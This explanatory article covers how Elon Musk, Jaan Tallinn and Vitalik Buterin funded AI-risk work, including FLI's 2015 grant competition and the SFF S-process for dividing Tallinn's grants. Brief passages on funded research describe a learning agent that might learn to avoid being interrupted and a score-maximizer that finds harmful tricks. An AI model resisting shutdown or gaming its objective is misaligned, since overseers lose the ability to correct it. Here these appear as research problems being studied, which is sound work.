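# How Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin funded work on AI risk

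## The three donors and the organisations they paid

Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin grew rich from technology and have each given large sums to research, policy work and public advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people in this field look for ways to control systems more capable than their makers. Others draft laws or run campaigns, such as the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI models. Musk and Buterin both gave to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that Tallinn helped to found. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 for a research grant competition. In 2021 Buterin gave Shiba Inu (SHIB), a meme coin, or cryptocurrency based on a joke, and the gift yielded roughly half a billion dollars. Tallinn has been giving since 2009, in recent years through the Survival and Flourishing Fund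 (SFF), which organises grant recommendations for him.

Before 2015 the field had few sources of money besides rich individuals. Researchers normally apply to science agencies, which rely on established academics to judge proposals, and most of those academics kept away from this subject. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn on stage at Effective Altruism Global (2018), a conference for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, recalled that eight to ten years earlier a worry about AI going wrong was too weird for any respectable tenured computer scientist. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, the 2015 competition was the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for keeping AI safe. Rich individuals could give without a panel's approval, and small donations could make a large difference. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy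 us?*, a 2018 profile of Tallinn, reports that the foundation of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had given $1.6 million to one small institute in California, and that Tallinn had given it a little over $600,000 in nine years.

### Where the fortunes came from

Musk left South Africa at 17. He made his first money from Zip2, which supplied media firms with online maps and directories. Compaq bought it in 1999 for about $307 million, and Musk's share was about $22 million, according to iProUP's *De limpiar calderas a un imperio de u$s800.000 M* (2026). He then founded an online bank, X.com, which merged with the company behind the payment service PayPal. eBay bought PayPal in 2002 for $1.5 billion in shares, of which Musk received about $175 million. He put most of that money into rockets and electric cars.

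SpaceX and Tesla now make up most of Musk's wealth. A Wall Street Journal analysis carried in Hindustan Times' *$3.6 Million an Hour* (2026) put the total at about $970 billion just before SpaceX listed on the stock market in June 2026. That included $538 billion in SpaceX shares, $167 billion in Tesla shares and about $150 billion in options on the two companies. The total changes with share prices. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) put it back above $1 trillion in October, while the Forbes estimate that iProUP quoted in November was about $812 billion. Musk was far less rich in 2015, but $10 million was still under 6% of what he had made from PayPal alone.

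Tallinn is an Estonian programmer with a degree in theoretical physics. He learned to program in the 1980s in Soviet Estonia, where a classmate's father with a government job let a few bright children use mainframe computers. With two schoolmates he wrote a game called Kosmonaut and sold it to a Swedish company for $5,000. The three later programmed Kazaa, a network on which users copied files directly from one another's machines, and then Skype, the internet telephone service. eBay bought Skype in 2005 for $2.6 billion, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. Popular Science reported that Tallinn sold his shares after that purchase. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* says he sold in 2009, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

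Tallinn added to his Skype money by investing in start-ups. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 of them, including the AI laboratories DeepMind and Anthropic, Semafor reported. He also held cryptocurrency. When he made a five-year giving pledge in 2020, he set the yearly amount in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, which suggests he expected to pay much of it from his crypto holdings. His AI shares have since outgrown his other assets. His stake in Anthropic, which cost him about $60 million, was worth $15.6 billion at the price set for the company's stock market listing in November 2026, though he cannot sell it yet.

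Buterin was a teenager in Canada when he proposed Ethereum in 2013. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Bitcoin, the first well-known blockchain, mainly records payments, while Ethereum also runs programs, and anyone can write one that issues a new coin. Buterin's wealth is mostly in ether, but his gift to FLI came from Shiba Inu, one of the many coins issued on Ethereum. Its makers sent him half of the supply as a publicity stunt, and the paper value of his coins then rose past $1 billion. Buterin expected the bubble to burst soon, so he acted quickly. By his account, in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he exchanged some of the coins for ether, which he donated to various causes, and gave others directly to FLI and to CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort for India.

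### How Tallinn came to the subject

Tallinn is the only one of the three whose giving began with the theory of AI risk. In 2007, after his time at Skype and with no clear plan, he came across an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist. "Staring into the Singularity" predicted that machines more intelligent than people would end human civilisation within decades. Yudkowsky had by then written more than a thousand articles and posts. Tallinn wrote a program to collect them all, sort them by date and format them for his phone, and he spent most of a year reading them.

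The argument that persuaded Tallinn goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965. Designing AI systems takes intelligence, so a system that is good enough at it can improve its own design. The improved version will be better at making the next improvement, and the process may become too fast for anyone to stop. Tallinn told the 2018 conference that he checks such arguments for bugs, as a programmer checks code, and gives the conclusion some probability if he finds none. He still thought that runaway self-improvement could happen by accident in a laboratory, but he had also come to take seriously a slower and messier possibility. AI systems might reach human level without understanding their own workings. There would then be no sudden burst of self-improvement, but people would no longer be the best planners on the planet.

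Tallinn wrote to Yudkowsky and met him in March 2009 at a café near San Francisco airport, where they talked for four hours. Semafor describes Tallinn as a sceptic until that conversation, but in the email that Popular Science quotes, he already agreed that preparing for AI beyond human level was among humanity's top tasks. The meeting led to a first donation, a $5,000 cheque to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the California institute where Yudkowsky worked and which Thiel also supported. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013.

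Tallinn soon found that people who had dismissed the arguments about AI risk from unknown writers would listen to him, as an engineer of Skype. One was Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, who by Tallinn's account had heard the case many times but took it seriously only once someone with a practical record in software did. In 2012 Price, Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which studies threats to human survival, including AI, nuclear war and engineered disease. Tallinn gave it close to $200,000 at the start, and he also gave more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

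In those years Tallinn spread small sums widely. He gave seed money to capable people who wanted to work on the problem, and gave more if they lasted and produced something. Over about ten years he funded between 10 and 20 organisations and projects. Almost all were nonprofits, because he thought that a group aiming at both profit and the public good would do neither very well. In 2017 he decided to give much more, partly because he thought the economy might not survive the arrival of human-level AI, which would make money saved for later worthless. He could not manage giving on that scale just by talking to people he liked, so he asked a Berkeley charity to help him "institutionalize" himself. His later grant rounds are much more formal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve evaluators in three tracks, with Tallinn as the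 funder.

### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded FLI in 2014. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* lists them as Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist; and Tallinn. It dates the founding to March, but FLI itself says May, when it held a launch event at MIT. The five founders make up the board today, according to FLI's *Our people*.

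FLI was tiny at first, taking in about $201,000 in 2014 and spending about $22,000. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico where AI researchers from universities and companies met with economists, lawyers and ethicists to discuss what research would make AI safer. Musk's $10 million followed the same month and was far larger than any earlier gift to FLI.

Tallinn is a founder and director of FLI and has donated to it in the past. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* also records a $500,000 grant to FLI from SFF, so some of the money he gives away through a formal procedure has gone to an organisation he helps to govern. According to FLI's *Finances* page, he has one of five votes and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. Buterin, by far FLI's largest donor, has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

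### The legal forms

Most of the money passed through US charities. Such a charity has no owners and generally pays no income tax on donations or investment returns, and its US donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, it must file a public return with the tax authority each year, called Form 990, which lists its income, spending, assets and senior staff pay. A public charity may leave its donors' names off the published copy. The FLI figures for 2014 to 2024 given here come from these returns, which ProPublica collects on its *Future Of Life Institute* page.

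A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor contributes cash, shares or cryptocurrency, takes the tax deduction at once and gives up ownership. The donor can then recommend grants immediately or years later. The charity legally makes the final decision, but it nearly always follows the recommendation. Public records show the grant as coming from the charity, which can make it hard to tell whose money it was.

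An endowment is a pool of invested money that pays for an organisation's work over many years. In the strict legal sense, the donor forbids the charity to spend the capital. FLI, however, calls Buterin's gift unconditional and describes the part it has kept as "funds functioning as an endowment", an accounting term for money that a charity's board has chosen to hold back and could release. FLI did little fundraising in 2025 and used these funds to cover the gap between its income and its spending.

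A supporting organisation is a charity that exists to support another named charity and is tied to that charity's governance, often through the power to appoint directors. Because of this tie, US law treats it as a public charity and exempts it from many of the rules for private foundations, the more familiar vehicle for a rich person's giving. A charity with a large endowment can keep the money in a supporting organisation, and the charity will then look much poorer on its own Form 990 than it is.

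### Announced, received, spent

Adding up these gifts requires keeping three figures separate: the announced value (the sum a donor promises or the market price of the donated asset on the day), the cash the recipient ends up with, and the amount the recipient has spent, which may be far less for many years.

The cash from a gift in dollars should eventually match the announced value, though it may not all arrive in the same year. FLI's income from all donors was $2.1 million in 2015, the year of Musk's $10 million gift, and its total income since its founding did not pass $10 million until 2018. A gift of thinly traded coins can bring in less cash than its announced value, because selling the coins pushes the price down. FLI reported contributions of $670.5 million for 2021, nearly all of it presumably Buterin's coins at their value when they arrived. It reported losses on asset sales of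 $123.6 million that year and $90.0 million the next. Buterin estimates that FLI obtained around $500 million in cash, which is roughly consistent with those figures.

FLI's expenses fell from $379.0 million in 2022 to $16.3 million in 2023, although it had not closed a large programme. A charity books money it transfers to another organisation as an expense, even if the recipient simply holds it, and in 2022 FLI money set up a related body, the Lightcone Foundation. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities.

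Tallinn publishes both his pledges and the grants he makes. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he pledged 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price. For 2021 this came to $14.4 million, and he reported in *jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview* that he made $22 million in grants. For 2024 it came to $42 million, and Tallinn (2025), in *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, reported $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and software. Both grant totals are for what he calls endpoint grants, which exclude money still held by an intermediary. He also pledged at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round.

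| Year | Donor | Recipient | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Tallinn | Singularity Institute (now MIRI) | $5,000 | Cash given |
| 2012 | Tallinn | CSER, Cambridge | Close to $200,000 | Initial outlay |
| 2015 | Musk | FLI, for a grant competition | $10 million | Announced value |
| 2021 | Buterin | FLI | About $500 million | Cash from the sale of SHIB |
| 2021 | Tallinn | Many organisations | $22 million | Endpoint grants |
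| 2024 | Tallinn | Many organisations | $51 million | Endpoint grants |
| 2025 | Tallinn | Applicants to the SFF round | At least $10 million | Pledge |

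## Musk's $10 million and the 2015 grant competition

Musk's gift grew out of a conference that Tallinn paid for. In early January 2015, 79 people met for three days in Puerto Rico to discuss "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) credits Tallinn as the event's sole funder, and CSER, the Cambridge centre he had co-founded, helped to organise it. Musk, who was already an adviser to CSER, attended, and CSER (2015) announced the gift as coming from "CSER advisor Elon Musk".

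The conference led to an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. According to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the first drafts with Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the institute. The letter argued that AI was now successful enough for researchers to work on making it "robust and beneficial" as well as capable. Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind, and by the end of 2015 it had more than 8,600 signatures. In FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), Tegmark wrote that the letter had discussed keeping AI beneficial only "in vague terms", unlike a later FLI statement that mentioned superintelligence and threats to human survival.

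Musk cited the letter as his reason for donating. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement reprinted in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). FLI's *2015 a year in review* places his announcement at the end of the conference. The public heard of it on 15 January, and FLI opened the competition a week later. On the same day, Galef (2015) wrote for FLI in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* that Musk "has decided to donate" the money, and called it a pledge, which was accurate because most of the money had yet to arrive.

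### The call for proposals

FLI put about $6 million of the pledge into the first competition and kept the rest for whichever areas turned out best. Under FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), researchers at universities and other nonprofits could apply for up to three years of funding, starting in September 2015. A project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would pay a small team to work on one question. A centre grant of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million would fund a new research centre on AI policy and forecasting. FLI expected about half of the money to go to computer science and a fifth to policy, with the rest split between education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics.

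Applicants for a project grant had to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel screened these and invited the best applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts, whose names FLI kept confidential, then reviewed the proposals, and a panel of scientists met to rank them and adjust their budgets. US science agencies work in much the same way, but FLI went from call to awards in a little over five months.

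A proposal first had to aim at making AI more robust or more beneficial, and FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its abilities at the time. Vanian (2015) reported in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* that Dewey, who ran the competition for FLI, compared this research to the job of a safety engineer at a nuclear power plant, whose colleagues work on getting more out of the reactor.

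Reviewers then rated each proposal by the good they expected it to do per dollar. The eight factors they had to consider included scientific merit, feasibility, the team's qualifications, cost and the grant's effect on careers. Another factor was the likelihood of success multiplied by its importance, so a project that was unlikely to succeed could still win if its success would be important enough.

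FLI wanted to pay for work that ordinary funders would turn down. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also knew that academics who needed money might relabel their existing work. In *An International Request for Proposals*, a page of answers to applicants' questions, FLI warned that it would neither fund nor renew such projects. Applicants needed no academic credentials, and their institutions could take at most 15% of a grant for overhead.

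About 300 teams applied, asking for a total of about $100 million, a figure FLI later put at $105 million. FLI's *AI grant results* (2015) reports that roughly the strongest quarter went through to the second stage. On 1 July FLI named 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million.

### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Musk's contribution to the first round was $6 million. The rest came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker then closely tied to the charity evaluator GiveWell. It had named AI risk as a priority in March 2015 and saw the competition as the first attempt to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who now runs Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave several promising proposals unfunded. In May Open Philanthropy told FLI to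 expect at least $1 million, and after the final panel meeting in June it settled on $1,186,000. This was enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged to be among the strongest, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

The extra money also made it easier to meet a condition on Musk's gift. FLI had to spend his $6 million at $2 million a year for three years, but some projects lasted only one or two years. If one-year projects had taken $300,000 of the first year's money, three-year projects could have had $1.7 million a year, and $600,000 would have been left over in the second and third years with no project to spend it on. Open Philanthropy's money could go to the short projects instead. Lempel also reworked the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year schedule.

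Open Philanthropy thought well of the proposals that were about to miss out, and wrote that a large number of those submitted were excellent. FLI had polled its reviewers to estimate how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy's one reservation was that its staff, after reading the proposals, found significantly fewer very strong ones than that estimate had led them to expect. About eight of the 37 eventual winners had been below the funding line before the extra money came. If the panel was right about which proposals were the strongest, the competition needed little more than $1 million extra to fund them, although applicants had asked for almost $100 million more than they got. Outsiders cannot check the panel's judgement because the rejected proposals are confidential.

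The competition might have drawn a stronger field with less pressure to keep budgets small. Between the two stages, FLI emailed the finalists to say that a $250,000 project would have a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project a better chance still. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of dropping out because the application was too long for so little money. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was part of the reason, and that it helped explain why few of the winning projects involved deep learning, the training of large neural networks. That was a serious gap, because deep learning is the basis of today's leading AI systems.

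Open Philanthropy provided about a sixth of the money and had more influence on the choice of winners than Musk is known to have had. Amodei sat on the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* reports its staff's impression that none of the ten would have advanced without him. Musk's known conditions concerned the subject, the cap and the yearly schedule. Neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy describes Musk as helping to pick projects.

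### What the grants paid for

FLI's totals for the first round differ slightly. It announced about $7 million and later wrote $7.1 million, but the awards listed in its 2015 annual report add up to $6.7 million, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. Some of the difference may come from grants that FLI cut or did not renew, as its rules allowed. The annual report lists 32 project grants, one centre grant and four grants for conferences and education. The project grants averaged about $149,000, and ten were below the $100,000 that FLI had advertised as the usual minimum.

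More than a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. FLI wanted such a centre to study which policies were worth having, whether governments or companies should adopt them, and whether anyone could check compliance. One result was a paper by Bostrom on what happens when AI developers share their code and methods openly. The grant was also the most open to a charge of favouritism, because Dewey, who was helping to run the competition, was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute. Open Philanthropy disclosed that connection and many social ties between its own staff and the applicants. It still thought the panel had decided on quality, without unduly favouring mainstream academics or people already in the AI safety field.

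Some of the centre money supported technical work. FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits Bostrom's grant with "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. If an operator keeps stopping a robot whenever it goes outdoors, the robot may learn that going outdoors earns little, or even how to avoid being stopped. Armstrong and Orseau worked out how to keep interruptions from distorting what the program learns, so that it has no reason to seek or resist them.

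Russell's project on teaching machines human values received $342,727, the most of any project grant. Its best-known paper, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), came from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning watches a person act and infers what that person is trying to achieve. The paper turns this into a game between a human and a robot, who both receive the same reward:

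*R*(*s*, *a*, *b*; *θ*)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the human's action, *b* is the robot's action and *θ* stands for what the human wants, which only the human knows. The robot's reward also depends on *θ*, so the robot does best by finding out what the human wants. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot, which can mean acting differently than they would if they were just getting a job done. Russell made this idea the core of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

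Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on a related problem. Most methods for inferring what people want assume that they choose well, but people often do not. A program that observes a student putting off an essay every night might infer that the student does not care about it. Evans and two colleagues built models that infer people's preferences while allowing for procrastination and mistaken beliefs. Their first two papers date from 2015, at most four months after the grant began, so some of the work must have started before the money came.

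Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, the small institute that Tallinn and Thiel had supported, received $250,000 for mathematical work on keeping very capable systems in line with human interests. The grant helped pay for a paper by Jessica Taylor on "quantilizers". A program that maximizes a score may find a harmful trick if the score is a poor measure of what people want. A quantilizer instead starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of them. If *q* is 1%, its expected harm is at most 1/*q*, or 100, times that of picking an ordinary action at random. This limit is loose, but a program that always takes the highest-scoring action has no such limit.

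Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University won $200,000 to work on systems that detect situations their designers did not foresee, then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Peter Asaro of the New School in New York received $116,974 to study who should be liable when an autonomous machine breaks the law or hurts someone. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, received $50,000. He proposed training a system to do what its human operator would have done if involved, which might give some of the safety of human control without a person approving every decision.

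### How Musk's money arrived

FLI ran the competition, and the plan was for it to recommend each grant to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which would send the money to the researcher's university. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives 1 September 2015 as the date of the first payments and 31 August 2018 as the end of the longest grants.

The tax returns collected by ProPublica show roughly how the money came in. Readers can compare them with the spending listed in FLI's annual reports, including the *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

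| Year | Contributions from all donors (Form 990) | Expenses (Form 990) | Spending in FLI's annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.11 million | $1.70 million | $2.9 million |
| 2016 | $3.29 million | $2.71 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $2.30 million | $1.95 million | $2 million |
| 2018 | $2.72 million | $2.99 million | $3 million |
| 2019 | $2.38 million | $1.28 million | Not given here |

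Contributions over the five years total $12.8 million, which could include $10 million from Musk, but only if he gave it in installments. Payments of about $2 million a year would fit both the totals and the condition on the first $6 million. The returns don't list donors, so they do not prove this.

Some money in 2015 seems never to have passed through FLI's own accounts. Its income that year was too small to include both $2 million from Musk and the $1.186 million from Open Philanthropy, so at least part of one sum must have come later or gone straight into the donor-advised fund. FLI's annual report also lists $1.2 million more in spending than its tax return. Most of that spending was on the first grant payments, and the likeliest explanation for the difference is that the fund paid some of them directly. From 2016 to 2018 the two spending figures match closely each year, so by then the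 grants seem to have gone through FLI's books.

The giving reported by Musk's charity, the Musk Foundation, does not include a $10 million payment to FLI either. Quartz examined the foundation's reported giving and found that 86% of it went to three organisations. YC.org, a research group set up by the start-up investor Y Combinator, received $10 million, and two donor-advised funds received $50 million between them. That left just under $10 million for all other recipients together. The foundation could have paid FLI in instalments, but Musk could also have given personally or through one of the donor-advised funds, in which case the foundation's returns would not list FLI as the recipient.

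### The 2018 round

Musk's original $10 million also paid for a second competition, which FLI opened in December 2017 (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). FLI thought that research on near-term safety was by then well established, so it limited this round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. Competition was stiffer than in 2015, with 181 applications requesting $47 million in all. FLI gave a total of $2 million to ten of them.

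The two largest grants were $276,000 each. One supported the Governance of AI Programme led by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and the other went to Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control a very general AI system. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to model whether competitors in a race to build AI would keep to safety agreements. Evans won again, with $225,000 for a project on breaking hard questions into small pieces that people can answer separately. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist who had received $250,000 in 2015, also won a second grant.

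FLI seems to have paid these winners faster. In the first round it had split three-year grants into one-year grants because of the way its own funding arrived, and some researchers had told Open Philanthropy that this made planning and hiring harder. In 2018 FLI spent $3 million, most of it on the ten new teams, so they must have received more than $1.5 million of their $2 million by the end of that year.

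Together the two rounds used between $7.3 million and $8 million of Musk's money, depending on which total for the first round is right. FLI's 2019 income could have included another $2 million payment, but there was no third competition in those years. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) reports a further $4 million from the Musk Foundation to FLI. That is more than was left of the pledge after the two rounds, so at least part of it must have been new money.

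### What came of the grants

FLI credited the first round with 43 papers, 15 workshops and five university courses by the end of 2016. For 2017, it counted 33 more papers and said the winners took part in 118 conferences and workshops. FLI described the 43 papers as peer-reviewed, but the list in its 2016 report includes an Oxford technical report and working papers from MIRI. The counts also don't measure how widely read or influential each paper was.

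Open Philanthropy's 2017 review is more useful, although Open Philanthropy had a stake in the result and had not studied the projects in depth. Dewey, who had joined its staff by then, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. It was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy. It would probably not have funded these, and some might have gone ahead anyway. Eight more grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, who were somewhat likely to have done similar work without the money. On this view, the competition made a clear difference to about a third of the projects it funded.

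The review also found signs of the relabelling that FLI had tried to rule out. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as AI safety and then carry on as before, though it named no one. Several papers on FLI's list, such as one on the privacy of statistical inference and another on faster methods of approximate counting, would have fitted into an ordinary computer science programme. They may still have been useful for safety, and the researchers may have chosen the topics because of the grant. The low budgets made a change of direction less likely. Open Philanthropy calculated that many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

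Some of the competition's effects may have come through other funders. The NSF asked Russell for advice on a call for proposals, and he argued for language similar to FLI's. DARPA started a programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, which was also the subject of a $200,000 FLI grant to Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon. If the competition helped bring these about, they could matter more than the grants, because government agencies have far more to spend. But Open Philanthropy had no specific evidence of a link to the DARPA programme. The NSF had approached Russell partly because of the open letter, which was finished before Musk gave anything, so if any donor deserves credit for it, Tallinn does.

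It is just as hard to credit the gift for the recipients' later careers. Christiano later helped develop the now-standard method of training AI systems on human feedback. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford student whose summer programme received $88,050, used FLI money to run a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped to build the field. But both men were already committed to the subject when they applied. The grants may have mattered more to established academics such as Dietterich and Veloso, who had other things to work on. A competition with expert reviewers made the topic more respectable for them. Open Philanthropy had hoped this would be one of the main benefits, but said it did not know how large the effect had been.

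Projects just above the funding line were probably much like those just below it, so comparing the two groups over a few years could have provided a fair test of the competition's value. Open Philanthropy looked at the first-year reports of the eight projects that had been below the line until it added money. Six were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Nobody has published the same information about the applicants who lost, some of whom probably found money elsewhere and did the work anyway.

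The papers by Russell's group and by Armstrong and Orseau can be traced to particular grants, but there is no way to tell how much the field would have grown without the gift. FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* notes that AI safety research had expanded since the first round. Over the same period, however, deep learning had improved quickly, Open Philanthropy had begun to fund the subject independently, and OpenAI, which Musk helped to found in December 2015, had hired safety researchers.

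## How the S-process divides Tallinn's money

Once Tallinn decided to give on a larger scale, he needed other people to judge applications for him, and they would probably disagree. The S-process doesn't require them to agree, because each evaluator, or recommender, in effect spends a share of Tallinn's money on their own favourites. The expert panel in the 2015 competition, by contrast, had to produce a single ranking.

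The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits the method to Tallinn, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. Critch is an AI researcher on SFF's small board. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure (not the Lightcone Foundation), the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong. The "S" stands for "simulation" because, before Tallinn commits any money, he and the recommenders can see how much each organisation would receive if he gave a certain sum through certain people. In 2019 they did this with a spreadsheet, according to SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*. They now use an app.

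SFF only publishes recommendations and does not make grants itself (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Charities receive Tallinn's money through a donor-advised fund, and businesses receive grants from a related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp.

### From application to grant

Charities and some companies can apply. An individual needs a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers the money. SFF and Tallinn choose the recommenders. In 2021 Tallinn picked six from a list of people he thought would do the job well, using some randomness and a few rules of thumb, such as mixing newcomers with people who had served before.

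The recommenders read the applications and declare their conflicts of interest, and the group votes on each conflict. A recommender who has to stand aside may answer questions about the applicant but can't join the discussion or send the applicant money.

Each recommender then estimates how much good different amounts of money would do at each organisation. They investigate, write notes and meet to argue about the cases that could change the result. The software helps by picking out the applicants they disagree about most. Recommenders can revise their estimates until the end of the last meeting. Tallinn can read the notes and watch recordings of the discussions before he decides how much to rely on each recommender. The software then calculates a set of grants, Tallinn adjusts it, and SFF publishes the result. A round takes six to eight months.

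### The rule for dividing the money

Recommenders enter their estimates as marginal value functions. These curves give the good done by the next dollar, which falls as an organisation's needs are met. Write

*V*(*r*, *p*, *x*)

for the value that recommender *r* puts on the next dollar to project *p* when *p* already has *x* dollars from the round. The amount *x* includes money from every recommender, so a grant from one of them makes the project less attractive to the others.

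In 2021 a recommender set each curve with three numbers: the value *f* of the first dollar, the amount *L* beyond which more money would be useless, and a measure of how sharply the curve bends in between. With no bend, it is a straight line:

*V* = *f* × (1 − *x*/*L*)

If *f* is 10 and *L* is $500,000, the first dollar is worth 10, the dollar after $250,000 is worth 5, and anything after $500,000 is worth nothing. The software does not accept rising curves.

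Tallinn enters curves too, but his are about the recommenders. Write *D*(*r*, *y*) for the value he puts on letting recommender *r* direct the next dollar when *r* has already directed *y* dollars. If he trusts someone's first few choices but not their twentieth, he can make that person's curve fall steeply. The software then hands out the budget in small steps, which in 2021 were $1,000 each:

1. Find the recommender with the highest *D*.
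2. Find the project with the highest *V* for that recommender, and give it one step's worth of money.
3. Update *x* for the project and *y* for the recommender, and start again.

This continues until the budget runs out. In 2021 recommenders could also send money to an imaginary applicant called "hold", and that money went back to the donors for a later round. Several donors took part that year, each with a separate set of *D* curves.

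A recommender's numbers have no fixed unit. The rule compares them only with the same person's other numbers, so only their ratios matter, and doubling all of them changes nothing. A recommender in the 2021 round, who later published a long account of it, thought that honest estimates would have differed by factors of ten or a hundred between organisations. Nobody entered numbers that far apart, and recommenders mostly ranked the applicants and kept the values close together. This spreads money over more organisations, because the curve for a recommender's favourite soon drops below the starting value of the next organisation.

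### A worked example

Suppose that Tallinn has $400,000 to give in steps of $100,000. Recommenders A and B have considered three projects, X, Y and Z, and have put these values on the first, second and third step to each:

| Project | A's values | B's values |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Y | 5, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 1 |

Tallinn's deferral values are 1.0 and then 0.8 for A, and 0.9 and then 0.7 for B. A third step through either of them would be worth less than 0.7 to him. The software gives out the money as follows:

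| Step | Deferral value of A | Deferral value of B | Who directs it | That person's values for X, Y, Z | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | A | 10, 5, 0 | X |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | B | 2, 3, 9 | Z |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | A | 6, 5, 0 | X |
| 4 | Below 0.7 | 0.7 | B | 0, 3, 5 | Z |

X and Z get $200,000 each and Y gets nothing. In step 2, B's value for X has fallen to 2 because A has just funded X.

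A committee that averaged the two sets of numbers would choose differently. The averages are 7, 4 and 1 for X; 4, 2 and 0.5 for Y; and 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5 for Z. The four highest are 7, 4.5, 4 and 4, so X gets $200,000 and Y and Z get $100,000 each.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If B tripled every number, the committee would move $100,000 from X to Z, but the S-process allocation would not change.

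### Why one enthusiast is enough

Both recommenders see some value in Y, but it gets nothing because the one directing the money at each step prefers another project. Z gets half the money even though A thinks it is worthless, because A's opinion doesn't affect how B's share is spent. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), this is intentional, and the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that all of them are excited to fund.

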